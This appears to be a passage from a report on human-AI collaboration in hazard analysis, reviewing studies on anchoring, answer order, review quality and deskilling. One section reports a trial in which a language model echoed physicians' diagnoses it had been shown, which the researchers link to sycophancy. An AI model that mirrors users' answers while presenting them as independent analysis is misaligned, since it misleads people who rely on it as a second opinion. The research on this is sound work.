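Suppose the overflow has three possible causes, the sensor, the valve and the controller, and the sensor is the actual cause. With an accuracy of 1, the engineer and the AI each pick the sensor 66.5% of the time when they work alone. If the AI shortlists two causes and the engineer, who has already ranked all three independently, picks from that shortlist, the team is right 69.3% of the time. The team does better because the AI sometimes removes a wrong cause that the engineer would have chosen, and the engineer sometimes corrects the AI's order. Donahue and colleagues prove that, with a shortlist of two, the team is always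 more accurate than either party alone if the two are equally accurate and rank the causes independently.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends part of the result to longer shortlists. An equally accurate algorithm that agrees with the person on which option is best still improves on the person alone. The paper also shows that the most useful algorithm puts the right answer first and the least plausible ones next, because the person can easily reject those. Nobody can build such a shortlist without knowing the answer, but the result explains why an AI that makes the same plausible mistakes as the engineer is a poor partner.

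The result reverses when the engineer sees the AI's order first and treats it as the truth. Donahue and colleagues prove that with this full anchoring, the team does worse than the AI alone for any shortlist of at least two and any levels of accuracy. The proof pairs each success of the engineer with a failure. In a success, the AI ranks the valve above the sensor, but the engineer picks the sensor. Swapping the two in both rankings gives the matching failure, in which the AI ranks the sensor first and the engineer picks the valve.

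Fully anchored engineers have no knowledge of their own to draw on, so they depart from the AI's order equally often whether or not it ranks the true cause first. The AI ranks the true cause first more often than not, so these engineers replace a right answer with a wrong one more often than they correct a wrong one.

Most engineers would be only partly anchored. Donahue and colleagues represent this with a weight w. The engineer's ranking tends to stay close to a mixture of the true order, with weight 1 − w, and the AI's order, with weight w. For the three causes and a shortlist of two, their formulas give:

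| Anchoring weight w | Team picks the right cause |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% |
| 1 (full anchoring) | 55.2% |
| Engineer or AI alone | 66.5% |

In this example, the benefit of working together disappears before the weight reaches 0.25. The researchers also simulated choices among five options and found that a team can beat both its members if the anchoring is weak or the shortlist is short. With strong anchoring, letting the AI choose alone may be best. They found the same pattern when they replaced the Mallows model with one in which each party estimates each option's value with random error.

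The team's accuracy also depends on who makes the final choice. Suppose one party is right 74.2% of the time alone and the other 66.5%, and they rank independently. If the stronger party chooses from the weaker party's shortlist, the team is right 74.3% of the time, marginally more often than the stronger party alone, but this falls to 71.4% if the roles are reversed. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, where teams beat both members on average when the human was the stronger one.

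The theorem does not confirm Siddique's figure of 68%, because the two models allow different kinds of harm. Siddique's reviewer can only add to the AI's list, so the AI-first result cannot fall below the AI's 65%. In Donahue and colleagues' model, the person chooses from the AI's list, so they can replace a right answer with a wrong one but cannot add an option the AI left out. Listing hazards is closer to Siddique's model, while choosing a severity rating or the most likely cause of a fault is closer to Donahue and colleagues'. An engineer reviewing a draft hazard analysis does both kinds of work, so either kind of harm could occur.

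### What only measurement can settle

In both models, the same engineer and the same AI can produce better or worse work depending on when the engineer sees the AI's output. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the same point for teams of several people and AI systems, where the result can depend on which of them interact first. But these results follow from assuming that seeing an answer changes a person's judgement, and experiments are needed to measure how large that change is among engineers.

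Existing evidence is more useful for judging the direction of an effect than for estimating the value of β. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), for example, novices who inspected software requirements with a language model's help were less accurate at detecting problems, possibly because they left part of the inspection to the model. This result is consistent with a low β, but it doesn't show whether β is 0.3 or 0.8 for an experienced safety engineer.

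To test Siddique's main claim, an experiment would have to compare how many of the hazards missing from a draft are found by engineers who review it and by engineers who work alone. It would not have to separate his four mechanisms, since only their product enters the formula. Siddique assumes that reviewers find 10% as many of the missing hazards as engineers working alone. If an engineer finds 85 hazards alone and an AI finds 65, the AI-first workflow matches the engineer alone when reviewers find 67% as many, and matches the printed human-first result when they find 83% as many.

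## What experiments show about seeing the AI's answer first

Researchers have compared people who see an AI's answer immediately with people who give their own answer first. The participants judged defendants, meals, X-rays and patients, not hazards. Those who answered first tended to copy fewer of the AI's mistakes but also to accept fewer of its correct answers. In most experiments, answering first hardly changed overall accuracy.

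### Early experiments with people recruited online

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several ways of giving people an algorithm's prediction. In one part of the experiment, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases with known outcomes. One group worked alone, one saw the algorithm's estimate alongside the case, and one gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterward. Of the other three groups, one saw the algorithm's estimate already filled in as their answer, one saw it with an explanation, and one learned the true outcome after each case.

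People who answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction made the most accurate predictions in both parts of the experiment. They also considered each case twice, so the extra attention may explain some of the gain. In every group, including this one, people misjudged their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to how well it performed.

The task was also very hard. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' predictions about the defendants averaged 0.768 and the algorithm's scored 0.803, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.75. The participants had little knowledge of their own for the algorithm to displace, so an engineer who finds most hazards unaided could lose much more by seeing the AI's answer first.

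*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before they see AI advice. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants worked without it, and some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the three delayed designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button for the suggestion.

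| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, participants in the delayed designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those who saw its suggestion immediately. But the two groups did equally well over all meals, so the delayed group must have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the meals the AI got right was about 67% in the delayed designs and 72% with immediate suggestions. At those rates, a delay improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

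An engineer who agrees with an AI less often does not necessarily have better judgement. Rejecting a real hazard because the AI suggested it leaves the analysis as incomplete as accepting an AI draft that omits one.

When the AI was wrong, participants in the delayed designs still found the right ingredient less often than participants without AI (27% of meals compared with 49%). The three delayed designs did not differ significantly from each other, so some people who answered first probably had the right ingredient and then changed their answer. Recording a first answer protects a finding only if somebody has to justify removing it. The experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait, although only answering first leaves a record of what the person thought.

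Participants found the designs that delayed the AI's answer more complex. Those who trusted or liked an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses a workflow by asking engineers which they prefer could easily choose a poor one. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the delay than people who don't.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) varied what the AI showed but kept the timing the same. They asked 302 people to sort 12 houses into low, medium or high price, with an AI that was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price categories, also without the answer.

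| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Hiding the AI's answer made people disagree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their predictions. People who saw the evidence for every price copied the AI's errors just as rarely, but they kept more of its correct answers, made slightly better predictions and took no longer. A tool for severity ratings could similarly set out the case for "minor", "serious" and "critical" and leave the choice to the engineer. The engineer's judgement would then depend on the quality of the evidence. In a smaller follow-up, participants followed evidence that clearly supported the wrong price for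 one house.

### Experts who answered first and rarely changed their minds

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with experts. Fogliato had found no difference between the orders in a 2021 experiment with lay people, similar in design to Green and Chen's. In the 2022 study, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 listed findings were present. Half of the radiologists had at least nine years of experience.

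The AI gave a likelihood for every finding and put a red triangle next to those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results immediately, while the other eight saw them only after giving provisional answers, which they could then change. A finding counted as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
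|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Missed findings | 16% | 17% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

As with the meals, the radiologists who answered first did a little better when the AI was wrong and a little worse when it was right. The study had only 19 participants, so most of these differences could be due to chance, and the researchers used a more lenient significance threshold than usual.

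Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding as absent would have been 93% accurate, which is higher than either group. The share of findings missed is closer to what matters in hazard analysis, and it was almost the same in both groups.

The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings near the 60% mark. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating from the start identified a finding 20% of the time when the AI rated it at 55 to 59%, and 48% of the time when the AI rated it at 60 to 65% and added the triangle. In the group that answered first, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%. Findings just above and just below the mark should look much alike, so the triangle probably swayed the first group. A hazard tool that highlights every entry above some risk score could affect reviewers in the same way.

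Seeing the AI's flag first made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with it on findings that would need urgent treatment. They agreed 67% of the time when they saw the flag at once and 65% when they answered first. For less critical findings, they agreed 76% and 65% of the time. The radiologists may have thought harder when the animal's life was at stake. Engineers may do the same, but only for hazards they already recognise as serious. For example, a driver starting a second delivery at the tank looks harmless until someone works out that the controller may be off.

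The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Even where they disagreed with it, they changed just 5% of their answers. They kept their judgement independent, but the AI added very little to it. Siddique assumes in his model that engineers accept 70% of the correct findings an AI adds to their analysis. If they accepted only 5%, the human-first workflow in his example would find about 85 hazards instead of 90, no more than the engineer finds alone. The 5% in the experiment includes cases where the AI was wrong, so the radiologists may have accepted a larger share of its correct answers.

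Seeing the AI's output from the start had one unexpected advantage. When radiologists identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. For engineers, discussing such a disagreement with a colleague can be more useful than settling it alone.

Answering first did not slow the radiologists down substantially, although the researchers had expected it to. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individuals varied widely. The radiologists who answered first still felt that the AI saved them less time.

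### A trial with physicians and a language model

In these experiments, the AI or algorithm gave a label, a probability or a short suggestion. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used a language model that writes out its analysis, which makes it more like the tools that draft hazard analyses. They recruited 70 US physicians between December 2024 and January 2025 and gave them a specially prompted version of GPT-4, a model well behind today's best.

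Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they named up to three possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two other physicians scored every answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case into the AI and could use it from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers. They had to revise or confirm each answer. The AI was also meant to produce a table comparing its analysis with the physician's and criticising each diagnosis. Physicians in both groups could discuss the case with the AI before submitting.

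The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group scored 82%. Both scores were higher than the 75% the AI-second group got on its first answers, when the physicians were using only conventional resources.

AI-first had an advantage of 3.0 points over the other order, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The result makes a large advantage for either order unlikely, but a moderate advantage for AI-first is still possible.

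The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. The difference is roughly a third of a point on a four-point scale. This is the best result for AI-first in any of these experiments, and anyone who argues that engineers should do their own analysis first has to explain it.

This result is tentative because it was one of several secondary results, and the researchers' test treated each case as independent even though each physician contributed about four. The groups also differed in ways other than the order. The AI failed to display the joint analysis in 10% of the AI-second cases, and six physicians in that group did not always follow the instructions. A third of the AI-second physicians asked the AI nothing beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first group.

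Unlike the radiologists, the physicians who answered first used the advice. After seeing the AI's analysis, they improved their actionable decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. One likely reason is that the AI gave arguments, whereas the radiologists saw only a likelihood and a triangle. Having to revise or confirm each answer may also have helped. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, but a human-first team could easily copy both features.

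The physicians passed the weaker test of improving on the human alone, but neither group passed the stronger test of also beating the AI alone. The paper gives the AI's score as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure. All of these figures are based on 30 AI analyses, five for each case, and the AI's lead over the two groups was not statistically significant.

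Interpreting the order effect depends on how well the AI performs compared with the person using it. A physician who scores 75% alone improves on average by moving towards the answers of an AI that scores at least 87%. If an engineer finds 85 hazards and the AI finds 65, as in Siddique's example, moving towards the AI's answers is more likely to do harm.

### When the AI anchors on the person

The trial's AI-second workflow also had a weakness. The researchers had instructed the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. But the physicians pasted in the case and their answers together, so the AI already had the answers when it began the analysis that was meant to be independent.

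Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the AI seemed to echo the physicians. To check, they compared 29 AI analyses from each group, all on the same two cases, with the first answers of physicians in the AI-second group. The AI's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sample when it had received that physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had analysed the same case without them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

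The AI would have matched the physicians 3% of the time by itself, so most of the agreement in the AI-second group came from seeing their answers. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training can strengthen this tendency when it rewards answers that people rate highly.

This was a small, unplanned check, and the researchers used another language model to decide which diagnoses matched. They did not score the AI's analyses in the AI-second group, so it is not known whether these were less accurate. Repeating a correct diagnosis is harmless in itself, but it does harm when a physician treats the repetition as a second opinion.

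Similarly, if an engineer gives the AI a list of causes for the tank overflow and gets the same causes back in more detail, the engineer may conclude that the list is complete.

The remedy is to get the AI's answer before showing it the engineer's. The tool sends the AI only the system description and saves the result where the engineer can't see it. Once the engineer has recorded an analysis, the tool shows both and asks the AI to compare them. Telling the AI to ignore the engineer's list is not enough, because the AI in the trial had a similar instruction and still echoed the physicians.

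Other text can also reveal the engineer's answer. An earlier conversation about the tank may mention the sensor and the valve. A system description the engineer writes after the analysis may describe only the parts the engineer considered. The AI should therefore start in a new conversation and work from documents that existed before the analysis.

This turns the human-first workflow into parallel analysis followed by a review. It adds little work, because the AI's first pass takes minutes. A team can still use an assistant such as Shentu and Trapp's, which extends the engineer's own fault tree, as long as the AI has already completed a separate pass.

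Everett and colleagues did not test this remedy. A company can check whether it needs the remedy by running its AI several times on a past project, with and without the original engineer's list, and counting how many new hazards each run adds. The test doesn't require recruiting anyone, and it would also provide a measured value for how strongly the AI anchors on the engineer, to replace the one Siddique assumed.

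### An early comparison in STPA

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared three ways for experts to use ChatGPT in STPA, applying each to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. In the first, the experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole analysis. In the second, they prompted it at each step but did not question its previous answers. In the third, they examined each answer, added their own knowledge and wrote the next prompt accordingly. The researchers compared the unsafe control actions identified in these analyses with those in published analyses by human experts.

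With a single request, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of the published ones. Both step-by-step methods produced all the published ones and more, and the third method did best. It also required the most time and skill from the experts, so part of its advantage may come from their extra work. The researchers chose the published analyses themselves, and whoever guided ChatGPT may have known what it was supposed to find.

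ChatGPT produced the first answer at each step in all three methods. The study therefore supports close supervision of an AI-first workflow, but it does not show what would happen if the engineers went first. It also had no comparison group of engineers doing the same task without ChatGPT.

Qi and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts for the electricity system. A prompt that specified every element of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general prompt that gave ChatGPT a role and asked for specific, non-repetitive answers. The stricter prompt therefore gives reviewers a draft with a smaller share of wrong answers but more omissions, which are the hardest errors for them to notice.

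### What carries over to the search for hazards

None of these experiments had practising safety engineers carry out a hazard analysis in both orders. The results apply most readily to parts of an analysis with a fixed set of possible answers, such as rating severity or judging whether a listed hazard is credible. If engineers answer these questions before seeing the AI's answer, they will probably agree with it less often, whether it is right or wrong, and their average accuracy will probably change little. The choice of order then depends on how often the AI is wrong and which mistakes would be most dangerous.

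The participants in these experiments were given the options to consider. The radiologists had 33 findings to go through, participants in the meal task had lists of about ten ingredients, and those in the house task had three prices. An engineer searching for hazards has no such list and may never think of the delivery driver. The experiments could hardly have detected the narrowing of the search that Siddique describes, so the small differences in accuracy are weak evidence against it.

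The physicians' task comes closest, since they wrote their diagnoses in their own words. But they could name only three, and the AI offered five, so physicians in the AI-first group could do well by picking the best from its list. That is more like the shortlist problem Donahue and colleagues analysed than a search for every way a tank can overflow.

The experiments on order also favoured AI-first because the AI or algorithm was more accurate than the people in all of them. People who followed it gained on average, even when they copied some of its mistakes. Even so, AI-first never had a significant advantage in overall accuracy. These conditions may not hold in engineering. An engineer who is better than the AI can gain less from its answers and lose more from its omissions, though none of the experiments tested this case.

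Engineers may also accept an AI's additions more readily than the radiologists did. To accept a finding that the AI had flagged, a radiologist usually had to reverse a decision to mark it as absent. An engineer who has never considered the driver has no such decision to reverse when adding the hazard. If engineers do accept additions more readily, the human-first workflow would gain more from the AI in an open-ended search than the 5% figure suggests.

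The AI's tendency to anchor on the person's answer probably carries over to engineering most directly, because it depends on the model and the text it receives rather than on the engineer's psychology. Newer models may echo their users either more or less than GPT-4 did. A hazard list is much longer than three diagnoses, so it gives the AI more to repeat. Until a team has tested its own model, it should not count the AI's agreement with a list the AI has already seen as evidence that the list is complete.

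## Whether reviewers catch the AI's errors, and go on catching them

When a person checks an AI's work, the result depends on whether they notice its errors. The experiments on order tested this mostly in short sessions, but engineers may review AI drafts for years, often under time pressure, while doing less and less analysis of their own.

### Two ways to get a review wrong

A reviewer can accept wrong output, as when an engineer believes the AI's false claim that the drain can carry away any overflow from the tank. A reviewer can also reject correct output, as when the engineer deletes the driver's second delivery from the AI's list because "our drivers don't do that". An engineer who signs off a draft that omits the second delivery also accepts wrong output, even though the draft contains no false entry to question.

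Suppose an AI gets a share *p* of its severity ratings right. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ratings and wrongly changes a share *r* of the right ones. After the review:

share right = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × c

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers raises the share of right answers to 93.2%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer lowers the share to 97.5%. Even if the reviewer corrected every error, the share would reach only 98%, because they would still spoil about two right answers for each wrong one they fixed. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so the review could still be worthwhile if it corrected an error that would have killed someone.

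An early experiment with professionals found both a benefit from AI and a failure to catch its errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave tasks to 758 management consultants, some of whom had GPT-4. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. The researchers varied the type of task and whether consultants were trained to use GPT-4, but not the order of work, so the experiment can't show whether analysing the problem before using the AI would have prevented this drop in accuracy.

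### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

A later study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, measured how much people's judgement changes when the AI is right or wrong. The researchers, who also describe the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review 10 past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The four conditions were no AI, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, and the prediction and notes together.

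Participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

These percentages don't count mistakes. They compare the change in participants' concern with how well participants separated emergencies from other cases without AI:

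change in performance = shift in concern towards the right answer / gap in concern between emergencies and other cases without AI

Suppose participants without AI give emergency patients a 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. An accurate prediction that improves performance by 60% raises an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 8.8. A misleading prediction that worsens performance by 100% lowers the rating from 7 to 4, which participants would normally give to a patient not in danger.

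An average can hide this. If nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and the tenth worsened it by 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges), performance would improve by 43% on average. A hospital that looked only at the average would judge the system a clear success, even if its staff were overlooking some of the sickest patients.

The nurses and the AI seemed to have complementary strengths. The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy without it, so the team could have done well by relying on the nurses for those cases. But participants consistently misjudged easy cases when the AI's prediction was misleading. Different strengths help a team only if someone can tell whose answer to use, and the participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong. The researchers think the AI changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think participants were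 lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

A low correlation between an engineer's errors and an AI's, measured while they work separately, does not guarantee that the analysis will improve when the engineer reviews the AI's draft. For example, an engineer who would have rated a tank overfill as critical may rate it as minor after seeing it rated harmless in the AI's draft.

Most participants were students, and a dozen licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people from the AI's errors. The researchers also promote their own testing method, Joint Activity Testing. But other researchers found the same pattern in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, where people matching faces did much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong. Those participants' mistakes had no consequences, so they may have checked less carefully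 than someone with real responsibility would.

### Physicians who improved on poor advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which experienced physicians coped better with a poor AI. Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection, and physicians treat it partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers first compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment 6,928 past patients received. They estimated that the AI's choices were better overall, but not in several kinds of complex case.

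Then 228 critical care physicians each received up to six complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment in advance. Each physician saw one type of AI advice on all cases but one, which they judged without AI for comparison.

| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
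| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better decisions than they would have by always following it, and significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid. But no type of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice at all, so the experiment is stronger evidence that physicians can avoid being misled by a poor AI than that they benefit from its advice.

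The researchers had expected the less direct advice to protect physicians' own reasoning. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, people made better use of an AI that gave evidence for every option instead of an answer. But in this study, some physicians were frustrated by getting several conflicting options, and they followed poor options about as readily as good ones.

Physicians given a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when they had no advice, and the increase was similar for good and poor recommendations. But when the recommendation was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different drug plan. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best than those further away. A few physicians wrote that the AI's recommendation had made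 them think harder about the patient.

Engineers could adapt the AI's advice in the same way when they rate severity or choose safeguards. If the AI suggests testing the tank's level sensor more often, the engineer might add a second sensor instead. But if the AI leaves out a hazard, the engineer has no entry to adjust.

The physicians may have resisted poor advice better than the nursing students because of their experience, but the tasks were also very different. The nursing students did worst on cases they would have found easy alone, while the sepsis cases were hard for everyone.

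### Responsibility and disagreement

Organisations often try to make reviewers careful by holding them responsible for the result, and there is some evidence that this works. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested several ways of assigning responsibility. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed the attention checks, 24 in each group. For each of 10 written cases, the physicians gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses differed, physicians could revise theirs.

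One group received no statement about responsibility. The second read that physicians were fully responsible, and the third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth had "dynamic" responsibility, in which physicians were reminded of accountability when they and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
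|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, perhaps because physicians already feel responsible for their diagnoses. Equal responsibility led to much worse confidence ratings and lower diagnostic accuracy, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance. The dynamic group was significantly more accurate than every other group.

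The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at about the same rate, and more often than the other two groups. Since the groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, the dynamic group probably did better by choosing more carefully which diagnoses to change. A company that only counts how often engineers overrule the AI would miss this difference.

The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The groups were small, and the dynamic group's confidence gap is surprisingly low for physicians who each judged only 10 cases. Liu and Wu recorded their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They also didn't test the reminder separately from the rule about responsibility, so a plain request to look again might work just as well.

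If the reminder is what helped, the human-first workflow has an advantage, because a tool can detect a disagreement only if the engineer has already recorded an answer. The tool still can't catch an error that the engineer and the AI both make. In the trial, physicians whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight to the next case, whether the shared diagnosis was right or wrong.

In safety engineering, the person who signs the analysis is already fully responsible for it. This trial gives little reason to expect that the signature alone will improve the review.

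### When output grows faster than review

The participants in these experiments had a handful of cases to check, but a working engineer may face a growing queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines such a queue at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

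| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers have probably not kept up with the extra volume, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

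Reviewers scrutinized AI-written changes at least as closely as other changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those marked as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. Human review declined across the company because of the volume of changes.

The company also turned to AI reviewers. These may miss the same errors an AI author missed, because in Shi and colleagues' data the errors of two models overlapped more than those of a person and a model.

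Even so, reviewers accepted roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

Approval and reversal rates are weak evidence that review was still working. Reviewers decide what gets into the product, so the approval rate can stay steady while less careful reviewers let more faults through. The reversal rate counts only faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo. He and colleagues point out that neither measure captures hidden defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. If the share of faulty changes stayed the same while the volume tripled, the product would receive three times as many faults.

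Errors in a hazard analysis can go unnoticed even longer. Users may complain about faulty software within hours, but a tank with no safeguard against a second delivery can operate normally until a driver makes one.

### Where the saved time goes

Developers at the software company seem to have spent the saved hours mostly on producing more output, which the target rewarded, rather than on the deeper analysis that supporters of an AI draft expect. New features and bug fixes grew fastest, while maintenance work, which includes tests and documentation, grew only in line with the total. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

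He et al. could not see design discussions or other work outside the code, so some of the saved time may have gone to those. The company also pushed unusually hard for output. But nothing in the records suggests that reviewers used the saved time to review more thoroughly.

Siddique's AI-first formula shows why time given back to reviewers needs a specific purpose. Leaving the schedule unchanged raises the number of hazards found only from 68 of 100 to 70, because the reviewer still spends most of the time checking entries. If the reviewer also has enough time to search as thoroughly as an engineer with no entries to check, the number rises to about 82. The gain from 70 to 82 comes entirely from searching, though the total is still below the 85 an engineer finds alone. A manager who wants this gain has to reserve hours for finding hazards the draft missed, because reviewers with spare time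 and 183 entries to check will probably spend it on the entries.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to keep the ability to find what the AI misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors lost this ability at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Once they had introduced it, the centres used it on some days and not on others.

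The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before each centre introduced it and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

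With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. A comparison limited to the later period would suggest that the AI improved the rate by about three points. But the rate with AI was no better than in the doctors' earlier work, and possibly worse. A company that introduces AI and then tests engineers with and without it could likewise overestimate the AI's benefit, if using it has already weakened their unaided work.

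But the study can't establish that the AI caused the decline. The later patients were different people and may have had fewer growths to find. Poland had also suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. Hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The largest declines came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which might have fallen towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

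The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

Even if the AI caused the decline, three months seems too short for doctors with almost 28 years' experience on average to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated without the AI's help. The remedy depends on the cause, because attention can recover quickly, while a forgotten skill takes practice to rebuild.

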